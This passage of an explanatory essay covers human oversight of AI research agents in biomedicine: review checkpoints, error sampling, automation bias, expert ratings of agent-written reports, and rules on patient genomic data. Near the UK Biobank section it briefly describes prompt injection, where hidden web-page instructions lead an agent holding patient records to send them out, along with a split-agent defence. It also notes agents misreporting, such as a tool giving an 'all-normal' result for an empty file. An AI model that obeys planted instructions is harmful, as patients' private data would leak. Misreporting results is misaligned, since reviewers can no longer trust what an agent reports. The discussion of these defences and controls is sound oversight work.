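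During the run, a person should handle only the exceptions that change what the study means. Corpas and colleagues give an illustrative example in which an agent searches the protein-coding DNA of a child and both parents for variants that might explain a disease. When one program rejects an index file because it has the wrong format, the agent rebuilds the file and continues, which doesn't need anyone's approval. But if a third of the patients have no recorded diagnosis, leaving them out changes who the result applies to. A person should decide whether to do that, preferably without seeing how each option would affect the result.

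After an agent produces a result, the reviewer should examine the evidence behind it, including the records that influenced it most and the analyses the agent tried and discarded. Whether to act on the result is a separate decision, because it depends on the consequences of being wrong. A lead with a 10% chance of being right may justify two weeks of experiments on cells but would not justify giving a drug to patients.

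### Approving every step, stopping at checkpoints or reviewing at the end

Approving every step gives a person the most control in theory. If an agent takes 200 steps and each approval takes two minutes, the approvals take nearly seven hours, often far longer than the run itself. Almost all the steps will be fine, which makes the few bad ones easier to miss. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched for tools in cluttered images similar to airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading code is a different task, but a reviewer who has approved 150 harmless steps is probably not reading the next one very closely.

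Checkpoints take less time. Biomni-AD, a version of Biomni for Alzheimer's research, has one at the start, where the user approves the plan. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) presents a system with more checkpoints, called Deep Research (unrelated to OpenAI's product of the same name). It works in cycles of minutes, in which it searches the literature, runs analyses, updates its hypothesis and proposes what to do next. In each cycle, the user can approve the proposal, remove tasks, add data or change the objective.

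In the semi-autonomous mode, a separate agent decides after each cycle whether to continue or to pause for the user. It pauses for any of seven reasons:

- The findings contradict each other in a way that affects the main hypothesis.
- The user's question has more than one reading.
- The possible next steps lead in incompatible directions.
- The hypothesis is stable and further work would add little.
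- The system has already answered the question well enough.
- The same evidence supports competing conclusions.
- The next step is a large analysis that the user did not ask for.

By default, this mode runs for at most five cycles. The autonomous mode has a default limit of 20 cycles and no checkpoints, so the user defines success at the start and reviews the work at the end.

The seven reasons for pausing are sensible, but they depend on the agent noticing a problem, and a silent failure produces no visible sign of one. If the agent has swapped two alleles, the findings may still be consistent and the hypothesis may look stable, so the agent may not pause until it has finished. Some stops should therefore be written in ordinary code. For example, the software could halt whenever an analysis drops more than 5% of its patients, and always before the agent first sees the outcomes.

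Weidener and colleagues tested only the data analysis agent, so they do not show whether people get better results in one mode than the other. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *BrainPilot* that current agents "offer few defined points for expert intervention", which would make such a comparison difficult for most systems.

Review at the end is the easiest to arrange but leaves reviewers the most to read. According to Weidener and colleagues, Kosmos, a commercial research agent, works for up to 12 hours and executes an average of 42,000 lines of code per run. A reviewer who read 400 lines an hour, which is fast for careful work, would need 105 hours to read that code. In practice, people who review only at the end read the report and check some of the work behind it, so the value of their review depends on which parts they check.

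### How many records to check

If a person needs 15 minutes to find a trial's results and decide whether it met its goal, checking the trial labels from all 37,075 of the Virtual Biotech's agents would take over 9,000 hours, or about five years for one full-time reviewer. Checking a random sample of 300 would take about two weeks.

If the reviewer finds no errors in those 300, the calculation is the same as for an agent that catches every planted error. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%:

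$(1 - p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx 0.01$

An error rate of 1% would mean about 370 wrong labels among the 37,075. When a sample of n records contains no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so the reviewer would have to check 3,000 records and find no errors to bring the bound down to 0.1%. A single error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, or nearly 600 wrong labels.

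The effect of 370 wrong labels depends on which trials they belong to. Suppose the agents' main finding is that drugs against one group of targets succeed more often than other drugs. The group has 400 trials, and the agents labelled 120 of them (30%) as successes, compared with 20% of trials elsewhere. If 40 of those 120 were really failures, the true rate would be 20% and the finding would disappear. Those 40 errors would be only about 0.1% of all the labels. A random sample of 300 labels would probably include three or four trials from the group, and would have only about a 28% chance of including any of the 40 errors.

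If the reviewer instead checked 60 of the 120 apparent successes, they would expect to find about 20 errors. So it makes sense to start with the records that could overturn the conclusion. A program can find them by changing one label or removing one study at a time and recalculating the result. In the earlier blood pressure example, this would have identified the trial with the misread standard error.

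The reviewer should spend the rest of their time on a random sample of the other records, because influence and disagreement between agents will both miss some errors. To estimate the overall error rate from such a mixed sample, they weight each group by its size:

$\hat{p} = \sum_h \dfrac{N_h}{N}\, \hat{p}_h$

Here $N_h$ is the number of records in group $h$, $N$ is the total number of records and $\hat{p}_h$ is the error rate in the sample from group $h$. Suppose the reviewer finds 20 errors in the 60 influential records and 2 in 240 of the others. Pooling these gives 22 errors in 300, or 7.3%, but the weighted estimate is 0.9% because the influential group is such a small share of all records. If a report gave only the 0.9%, the figure would be accurate, but readers wouldn't learn that a third of the labels behind the main finding were wrong.

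### Do reviewers catch errors?

All these calculations assume that a reviewer recognises every error in the sample, but experiments suggest that reviewers miss some. In 2008, Schroter and colleagues reported sending the *BMJ*'s peer reviewers papers with nine major errors deliberately added. On average, the reviewers found about three of them. People wrote those papers, and agents' mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. But Miao and colleagues' experiment with opposing beliefs also suggests that reviewers miss errors, since the expert panel passed most of the agents' reports.

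Reviewers may not look up citations at all. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported at least 100 invented citations in about 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, but anyone can check them. A program, rather than expert reviewers, should look up the citations.

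Most experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, come from medical diagnosis. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the other doctors.

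Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by an AI system's errors. In an experiment published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was correct, the most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82.3% of the time and the least experienced 79.7%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 45.5% and 19.8%.

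People can also fail to use good advice. Corpas and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors with conventional resources (p = 0.60). GPT-4 alone scored substantially higher than the doctors. Adding a person to an accurate system therefore does not guarantee a better result, and a reviewer who rejects sound analyses as often as faulty ones only delays the work.

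These effects are probably not the same size when people review research. A diagnostic trial uses short cases with known answers, and the doctors have limited time. Someone reviewing an analysis can take a week, rerun the code and ask a colleague. But a doctor can form an opinion about a case without the machine, whereas nobody can tell what an analysis of millions of cells should find by looking at the cells. Seeing an answer before judging the evidence probably influences reviewers of research too, so they should label the sampled trials without seeing the agents' labels.

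Research groups can test their reviewers with planted errors, as developers do with agents. Planting errors also makes them more common, which should help reviewers stay alert. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors and find no others in 300 records, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.4%, or roughly 530 wrong labels. This calculation assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, which may be optimistic.

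### Expert ratings of a mouse-brain atlas

One of the largest recent tests of expert opinion on agents' research involved gene activity in mouse brains. For *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq*, Wigdor, Rohani and colleagues (2026) disabled 1,947 disease-associated genes and measured the response in over 7.7 million cells. In October 2026, OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research released a preprint on agents' analysis of these data. OpenAI introduced the work to the public in *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*.

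Each agent ran on GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences. The agent took one disrupted gene, examined how the cells had responded and searched the literature for an explanation. The researchers then combined the reports into a "reasoning atlas" that links genes, cell responses, papers and possible mechanisms. The analysis took 32 minutes. *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, puts the number of agents at nearly 2,000. It notes that PerturbAI's figure of "months to a year" for humans to do the same work is the company's own estimate and does not come from a test against a human team.

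Biologists compared 20 pairs of reports, each with one report by multiple agents and one by a single agent, without knowing which was which. They judged each report's novelty, the support for its claims, how much it deserved follow-up and their own confidence in it. They preferred the multi-agent report in 75% of reviews and the single-agent report in 16.7%, with 8.3% ties, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026).

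These percentages are consistent with 60 reviews, three for each pair, but three opinions on the same pair are not independent, so the effective sample is closer to 20. If the experts had preferred the many-agent report in 15 of 20 independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 51% to 91%. The preference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The experts also compared only reports from two AI systems, with no human-written report. They could prefer one report to another even if both explanations were wrong. They may also have been impressed by the number of papers cited. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* reports that in the largest test, the many-agent system cited over 700 papers and the single agent cited 11. More references can mean better support, but checking 700 at five minutes each would take 58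 hours. A stricter test would have included some reports based on shuffled data, to see whether the experts rated those lower.

According to menow.fr's *Des milliers d’agents IA analysent des cellules de cerveau de souris*, the researchers also compared ratings of novelty and scientific interest with those of blinded experts. At 15 minutes each, nearly 2,000 reports would take one expert about 12 weeks to read, so a reliable way to rank them would be very useful. But even if the ratings matched the experts' perfectly, they would only show which reports look interesting.

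An expert can suggest further checks on the atlas's leads. In one lead, disrupting DCTN1, a gene linked to a rare disease with Parkinson-like symptoms, increased the activity of genes for making cholesterol. The agents connected this with earlier work on faulty cholesterol transport and generated the question of whether DCTN1 affects where cholesterol goes inside neurons. Before paying for an experiment, a biologist might check whether disrupting many unrelated genes has the same effect. If it does, the change may be a general response to stress.

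In the other lead, disrupting Tsc2 changed the activity of many genes involved in communication between certain neurons, but disrupting Tsc1 had less effect on them. This is surprising because the two genes' proteins work together. The difference could be biological, or the disruption may have worked better for Tsc2. Someone who has run such experiments would probably first ask how well each disruption worked.

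### Who is able to judge the results

Agents let people run analyses that they could not have programmed. Previously, a biologist with sequencing data had to learn to code, hire someone who could, or make do with the available graphical software. Supporters of research agents see this change as a large gain, especially for small laboratories and hospitals that cannot afford a bioinformatics team. As some evidence for this, Corpas and colleagues report that within weeks of ClawBio's release, laboratory biologists with little coding experience were contributing working skills that had passed tests.

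Corpas and colleagues argue that agents let more people produce results without making more people able to judge them. An experienced analyst may notice a borderline quality measurement and investigate it, while an agent may pass over it and a beginner may not know that it matters. ClawBio's history supports this argument, since a computational biologist discovered that its drug-dosing skill gave an "all-normal" report for an empty file.

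In their comparison of human-led and agent-led work, Corpas and colleagues list "domain knowledge for validation" as the expertise that a user of an agent needs. That seems too little. A neurologist who knows a great deal about tau tangles could still accept OpenScientist's analysis of brain cells, which treated thousands of cells from eight donors as independent, because catching that error takes knowledge of statistics. A statistician might accept the Tsc2 result without asking how well each gene had been disrupted. Many findings therefore need at least two reviewers.

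Better agents could weaken this argument by explaining their choices and warning users about common mistakes. A non-specialist may already make fewer errors with a good agent than alone with a spreadsheet, and for many small laboratories that is a fairer comparison than one with an expert team. But users still have to decide whether a warning applies to their data, and an agent can't warn them about problems it misses.

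Fewer people may also be able to judge agents' work if researchers stop doing analyses themselves. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI before and after AI assistance became routine at their centres. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed, and recognising a growth on a screen is a different skill from criticising an analysis. Still, most people who are good at finding faults in analyses learned by running them, so research groups that hand all of that work to agents will need another way to train reviewers.

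### Who answers for a published error

Authors are responsible for errors in their papers, whichever tools they used. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, does not allow an AI tool to be an author because it cannot be responsible for the work. Authors must agree to be accountable for all of it. If an agent's mistake is published, the authors have to correct or retract the paper. Developers may have to fix the tool, and institutions have legal duties when patient data are used, but the authors are still responsible for what they published.

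This rule is clear, but it can put the blame on someone who had no realistic chance of catching the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A junior researcher who approves thousands of labels in an afternoon would be an example. The rule is fairer when the lead researcher must also show that reviewers had enough time, access to the logs and the authority to stop the work.

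Another approach is to publish results without vouching for them. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) announced three AI-generated results in mathematics, computer science and physics, described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. This is candid about what the manuscripts are, but it leaves much of the reviewing to people who did not produce them. It would also work less well in medicine, because a mathematician can check a proof from the text alone, while someone checking a claim about patients needs data that may be open only to approved researchers.

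Papers already have sections for recording who did what, but these contain little information about agents' work. *Tera-MIND*, a study that simulates mouse brains, is typical. It lists authors' initials under tasks such as methodology and investigation, and a separate declaration says that the authors used ChatGPT to polish the text, reviewed the result and take full responsibility. This is adequate for help with writing, but if an agent had chosen the tests and written the code, readers could not tell from such a declaration whether anyone had checked the analysis. Many journals use a standard list of contributor roles that includes validation, so authors could at least name the people who validated the work.

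A more useful record would go decision by decision and show what each person had seen at the time. For a study of drug targets, part of it might look like this:

| Point | Person | What they saw | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Epidemiologist | The plan, with no results | Treat missing outcomes as unknown |
| During the run | Statistician | A list of duplicate trials, without outcomes | Keep one entry for each trial |
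| Evidence | Two trial specialists, working separately | 60 influential trials, without the agent's labels | Correct four labels and rerun the analysis |
| Action | Head of the laboratory | The new result and the specialists' notes | Pay for one experiment in cells |

The software can save most of this automatically, along with how long each reviewer spent. If an error turns up after publication, investigators can then see whether a reviewer had the evidence and missed it, or approved a summary that left it out.

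## Rules on access to patient data and on medical use of findings

A reviewer can check an agent's work on patient records only if the rules allow both to read the records. Data custodians, the organisations that hold the records, set those rules. Medical regulators usually get involved much later, when someone wants to give patients a drug or a test result based on a finding. Researchers can therefore use an agent to produce a finding and publish it without any regulator reviewing it.

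### Why genetic data cannot be fully anonymous

Before custodians share health data, they replace names and addresses with codes. This does not make a genome anonymous, because the genome itself is almost unique. Suppose a variant has two equally common alleles, A and G. A quarter of people have two copies of A, half have one of each, and a quarter have two copies of G. The probability that two unrelated people match is:

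$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 = 0.375$

For 20 such variants that people inherit independently, the probability is $0.375^{20}$, or about three in a billion. Someone who knew a person's results for those 20 variants could search for them among 500,000 people, with only about a 0.15% chance of matching a stranger. Consumer genetic tests read hundreds of thousands of variants.

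The searcher also needs a source that links DNA to a name, such as a genealogy website. In 2013, Gymrek and colleagues used such sites to identify nearly 50 people from supposedly anonymous public genomes. Custodians could delete or blur more of the variants, but researchers need that detail. People cannot change their genome after a leak, and their close relatives share much of it.

The privacy risk depends on what the data contain. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, does not count all genomic information as personal, because a stretch of DNA on its own may be hard to link to anyone. A GWAS table of averages is therefore much safer to share than one person's genome and medical history.

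Medical histories can also identify people without any DNA. GeekWeek's *Wyciek danych z UK Biobank. Poufne informacje medyczne w sieci* summarises an investigation by The Guardian into UK Biobank files researchers had accidentally put online. One file listed the sex, birth month and year, and dated hospital diagnoses of over 400,000 people. With one volunteer's consent, the journalists found that person's record using their birth month and year and one major operation. UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, so only about 550 people in such a file would share the same sex, birth month and birth year, and few of them would have had the same operation at the same time.

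UK Biobank knows of no case in which someone identified a participant without that participant's cooperation. But its oversight committee found little hard evidence about the size of the re-identification risk, according to a report published in June (UK Biobank, 2026). The committee wants new research that takes the latest AI models into account. Research agents are good at combining sources, which is also how people re-identify patients. An agent might re-identify a patient by accident if it searched the web for an explanation of that patient's unusual history.

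### What changes when an agent handles the data

Many agents use a language model that runs on an AI company's servers, so the company receives whatever the agent reads. This can happen even if the analysis runs on the researcher's own computer. If the agent prints the first five rows of a table to check the column names, five patients' records go to the company.

Data custodians approve individual researchers, and agents also work through those researchers' accounts. In April 2026, UK Biobank learned from an anonymous email that someone was offering its data for sale on a Chinese shopping site. UK Biobank found three listings, at least one of which appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers, according to Murray (2026), in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*. It believes that nobody bought the data. In two of the three cases, someone not registered on the project had used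 a registered researcher's account.

UK Biobank's cloud platform had controls against downloading individual records, but nobody checked the files that researchers exported as results. People misused the platform, but an agent with the same access could export patient records by mistake, for example by saving an intermediate table in the results folder.

Published code, which some journals require authors to share, can also contain patient data. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* warns of this risk and claims that UK Biobank identifies such cases within 24 hours. However, GeekWeek reports that some files stayed available for a long time in other archives, despite about 80 legal requests to GitHub, a code-sharing site, in the second half of 2025. An agent's complete log carries the same risk because it contains the output of every step. Custodians should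 keep the full log with the data and release a version without individual records.

An agent that can reach both patient records and the internet has another weakness. A web page may contain hidden instructions, and the agent may follow them and send records out. UK Biobank is adding controls on uploads from untrusted sources as well as on downloads, according to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*

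### Access terms in the United States and the United Kingdom

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which controls access to many of the largest genetic datasets, set out its terms for generative AI on 28 March 2025 in *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*. Researchers may not put controlled-access data into public AI tools, because their agreement forbids them to share the data with anyone not named in their approved request. The transfer itself breaks the agreement, even if the company promises not to train on the data.

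Researchers may train their own generative models on the data if NIH approves. NIH treats the trained model, including its parameters, as a derivative of the data. Researchers may share it only with collaborators who also have approval, and must delete it when the project closes. They can ask to renew the project to keep using the model. NIH described these limits as temporary, and its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked for ideas on preventing leaks from models.

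Since 25 January 2025, anyone who stores or uses controlled-access genomic data from NIH has had to do so on computers that meet a federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171 (University of Delaware, *Important Update to NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy*, 2025).

In December 2025, NIH proposed a single policy for all its controlled-access data. According to CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance, the data that would generally need controlled access include individual-level trial data and genomic, protein and gene-activity data. Institutions could share these data openly only if participants' consent allowed it and the risk was very low, or if the law required it. Agents would lose open access to some of the data they can now download.

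UK Biobank also bans researchers from putting individual-level data into public generative AI models, but its terms for trained models are looser than NIH's. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* requires researchers to return a trained model's parameters to UK Biobank, but also lets them license the model to others if they themselves judge that it cannot reproduce participants' records or generate equivalent ones.

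UK Biobank's oversight committee saw "a reasonable prospect" that users could prompt a trained model to reproduce participants' data. NIH's rule is safer than UK Biobank's, but it makes published models harder for outsiders to test. UK LLC, which links long-running British population studies to health records, is stricter than either. It does not allow anyone to bring a pre-trained model into its secure environment or take any model out, so an agent based on an existing language model cannot work there.

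UK Biobank closed its platform on 23 April 2026 and planned to reopen it in stages from September. According to UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP*, researchers would not be able to download any results at first. Staff would then check a limited number of files by hand, and automatic checks were due by early 2027. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* reports that outside experts had judged the platform secure. In mid-November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that UK Biobank would also vet researchers and institutions more strictly.

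Manual checks will limit what agents can export. If a file takes ten minutes to check, 2,000 files from one agent would take over 300 hours. Researchers will need their agents to export a few small tables instead of everything.

Other British custodians face similar expectations. The UK government's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), issued in July, covers custodians of human genomic data that receive government funding. They should use secure data environments and control access from abroad, according to *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) by the Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees research ethics committees.

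### The European Health Data Space

Under the European Health Data Space Regulation, in force since March 2025, researchers using health records in the EU will normally apply to a public body for a data permit and work in a secure processing environment. Only people covered by the permit may have access, and access logs must be kept for at least a year. Users may download only non-personal data, such as anonymised statistics.

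These rules apply from 26 March 2029 for most types of data, and from 26 March 2031 for some other types, including genetic and clinical trial data. According to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), the European Commission planned to adopt detailed rules for HealthData@EU, the cross-border infrastructure, in late 2026, and these would also apply from 26 March 2029.

A permit covers people, so an agent will presumably have to work under a named researcher's authority. That researcher would need to know what the agent is doing, which is difficult if it runs hundreds of queries overnight.

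### Where to run the agent

| Arrangement | Where individual records stay | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent works inside a secure environment | With the custodian | The custodian can log every query and check every export | The agent may have no internet access, and some custodians ban outside models |
| Only summary results leave each site | At each hospital or company | Institutions that cannot share records can still take part | Repeated summaries can reveal facts about one person |
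| The model runs on the researcher's own computers | With the approved researcher | No AI company receives the data | Safety depends on the researcher's security, and smaller models make more mistakes |

Researchers who keep patient data in a secure environment can split the work between two agents. One works outside the environment, searching the literature and writing an analysis plan without seeing any patient records. After a person approves the plan, the other agent runs it inside. This prevents instructions hidden in a web page from reaching an agent that can read patient data, unless they end up in the approved plan.

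In federated analysis, only summaries of the data leave each site. C-BRAIN, a consortium for research on Alzheimer's and similar diseases, uses a federated design so that drug companies can contribute unpublished results. WashU, a founding member, states that proprietary data can inform the consortium's AI tools "without being exposed or transferred". WashU does not specify in its announcement what leaves each site, so readers cannot judge how strong the protection is.

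Summaries can still reveal information about individual patients. Suppose an agent asks a hospital how many of its 100 patients with a disease carry a variant, and the answer is 12. The agent then repeats the query but excludes patients over 90, and the answer falls to 11. Only one patient is over 90, so that patient must carry the variant. A rule against reporting counts below ten would have allowed both queries. An agent that tries many versions of an analysis can easily expose a patient's data this way by accident.

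In 2008, Homer and colleagues showed that someone who has a person's DNA results can use a study's table of allele frequencies to tell whether that person took part. NIH removed many such tables from public view that year. Sites can reduce the risk by limiting queries or by adding a little random noise to the answers, though the noise makes them less accurate. Federated analysis also makes errors harder to find, so each site needs its own reviewer. The central team cannot see, for example, that one hospital recorded missing brain scans as normal.

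Running the model locally is the simplest way to avoid sending patient data to an AI company. Corpas and colleagues think it could also help laboratories in poorer countries, provided the software works with unreliable internet and modest hardware. A local model may be less accurate, however. In the TrialGenie tests, the small model Phi-4 made far more query errors than GPT-4o. Local models have improved since then, but researchers should test the one they plan to use. They also need a data custodian that lets them keep a copy of the data, which UK Biobank now rarely does.

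### A finding that becomes a drug target

An agent might link a genetic variant to inflammatory bowel disease and conclude that blocking a certain protein would reduce inflammation. If a company then decides to develop a drug against that protein, no regulator has to approve the decision, regardless of how the company made it.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance covers AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs, but explicitly excludes drug discovery. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) 2024 reflection paper on AI also covers discovery, which it considers generally low-risk because poor results mainly harm the company. But if the results become part of the evidence for a medicine, the EMA expects the company to follow the principles for non-clinical development.

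The EU AI Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, along with their output. The exemption would cover an agent built only to look for drug targets, but not a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra, whose developer also sells it for other purposes and so still has duties under the Act. Even where the exemption does not apply, drug discovery is not among the high-risk uses the Act lists.

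The first binding rules usually concern safety. Animal safety studies that support an application must follow good laboratory practice, which includes rules on record-keeping and quality control. Before the first human trial, the company needs permission from a regulator and approval from an ethics committee. They examine the safety data and whether the possible benefits justify the risks, but they do not normally repeat the genetic analysis that suggested the target. If the agent chose the wrong protein, a safe but ineffective drug could reach Phase 2 before anyone noticed, and patients would by then have taken its risks for no benefit.

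### A finding submitted to a regulator

Now suppose the drug reaches late-stage trials, and the company believes it works best in patients with the variant. To support this, it has an agent collect flare-ups of the disease from hospital notes. The FDA's draft guidance does cover this use, because the results could affect a decision about the drug. It sets out seven steps:

1. Define the question, here whether patients with the variant have fewer flare-ups on the drug.
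2. Define the context of use, meaning what the AI model does and what other evidence will help answer the question.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

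An agent may need much more testing in one application than in another. If a large randomised trial has already answered the question and the hospital notes only add detail, the agent has little influence. If the notes are the main evidence, the company has to do much more to show that the agent reads them correctly. When the model proves inadequate, the company can add other evidence, test the model more rigorously, introduce safeguards, change the model or abandon the use.

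Agents fit awkwardly into this framework because they can take different steps each time they run. One practical solution is for the company to have the agent write the analysis code, have people check it, and lock it before running it on the final data. The FDA could review that code like any other statistical program, but it would still need the agent's log to see how many other analyses the company had tried.

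The guidance was still a draft when the FDA and the EMA published joint principles for AI in drug development in January 2026. Before planning a submission, companies should check whether a final version has replaced it. FDA guidance is not legally binding, whether draft or final, but a company that ignores it takes a considerable risk.

The ten joint principles include a clear context of use, testing in proportion to risk, documented data sources and monitoring throughout a model's life. According to the EMA, they apply from early research to manufacturing and safety monitoring, so they cover more than the FDA's draft. But they are short and voluntary, and set no pass marks. The British medicines regulator is at an earlier stage. Arnold & Porter report that it has called for evidence on how AI could improve predictions of a medicine's safety.

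### A variant result returned to a patient

The same finding could reach a patient much sooner. Suppose a hospital research team runs the agent on its own patients' genomes and wants to tell one of them that she carries the variant. In the United States, the first rules to consider are those of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA). They require a research laboratory to be certified only if it reports a patient's result to diagnose or treat her or assess her health. The team would normally have a certified laboratory repeat the test on a new sample.

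A certified laboratory has to show that its method works and keep using the method it tested. Corpas and colleagues point out that if an agent selects the analysis software, the laboratory must be able to lock the versions, validate that selection and keep an audit trail. An agent that chose different programs for each patient would make this practically impossible.

Device rules may also apply. In 2024, the FDA issued a rule that would have brought tests developed by individual laboratories under its device regulations, but a federal court struck it down in March 2025. A laboratory that uses an agent within its own test therefore falls mainly under CLIA, while a company that sells software to interpret genomes may need the FDA's authorisation. The FDA lets developers of AI devices get some future changes approved in advance, but this covers planned updates, not an agent that chooses its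 own steps as it works.

In the EU, commercial genetic tests generally need an independent assessment before sale, though hospitals may make their own under certain conditions. The AI Act's research exemption ends when a hospital uses a research agent to help diagnose patients. Under the Act as passed in 2024, AI that forms part of a medical device or test is high-risk if the product needs an independent assessment. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and it is still unclear exactly which systems they cover. According to Arnold & Porter, the industry group MedTech Europe complained during a consultation on this question that the law is unclear for devices that combine fixed rules with AI. Many of the safer agents described earlier combine the two.

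### What journals, funders and ethics committees require

If the bowel disease finding is only published, none of these medical rules applies. The remaining checks come from institutions that were not designed to regulate AI.

Journals have the most direct control. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks authors to disclose their use of AI when they submit a paper, and to describe it in the methods section if AI collected or analysed data. It also requires authors to register a clinical trial before the first patient joins. No equivalent requirement covers an agent's search of existing data, where hidden repeated testing is much easier. Some journals now partly fill this gap by requiring reporting checklists for studies of public data.

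Funders mostly regulate how researchers manage data. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder in Britain, will apply a new data policy to funding opportunities from 1 April 2027. Innovate UK's *UKRI publishes new research data policy* describes simpler data management plans, good practice for sharing software and guidance on sharing data about people. A good plan could specify where an agent will run and who will keep its log, but the announcement doesn't mention requiring this.

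Ethics committees often do not review individual studies. In Britain, a committee approves the biobank as a whole, and the biobank then decides which researchers get access, as HRA's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* explains. In the United States, research on existing records that investigators cannot readily link to a person often needs no full ethics review. An agent working from public GWAS tables usually needs no approval.

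### Stricter early rules

The case for stricter rules is that a bad early analysis harms people other than those who ran it. Researchers waste time following it up, and volunteers may join a trial that had no chance of helping them. Relying on later checks also gets harder as agents produce more findings. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the campaign group medConfidential also raises consent, arguing that some people treat AI as an excuse to disregard patients' choices and that the rules are what make such research trustworthy.

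Most false leads fail in a cheap laboratory experiment, long before they could hurt a patient. A regulator that reviewed every lead would need a very large staff and would delay the good ones too. A rule only for agents would not cover the same poor analysis done by a person with free software. Large companies could also handle the paperwork more easily than small laboratories.

UK Biobank's closure shows how much strict controls can disrupt research. More than 20,000 researchers lost access for months, and some reported missed thesis deadlines and threats to funded projects. For access to data, that disruption is probably justified, because nobody can make a leaked genome private again. But requiring a licence for every exploratory analysis would be excessive, since other researchers can correct a false finding.

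It makes more sense to add conditions to decisions that institutions already make. A custodian could log every analysis on its platform and attach the total to the results it releases. A journal could then require that number before sending a paper to reviewers, who usually don't know how many tests were run. This would mean little extra work for researchers. But the log would not cover analyses of copies outside the platform. UK Biobank let about 1,500 institutions download data before August 2024, and about 700 have not yet confirmed that they deleted their copies.
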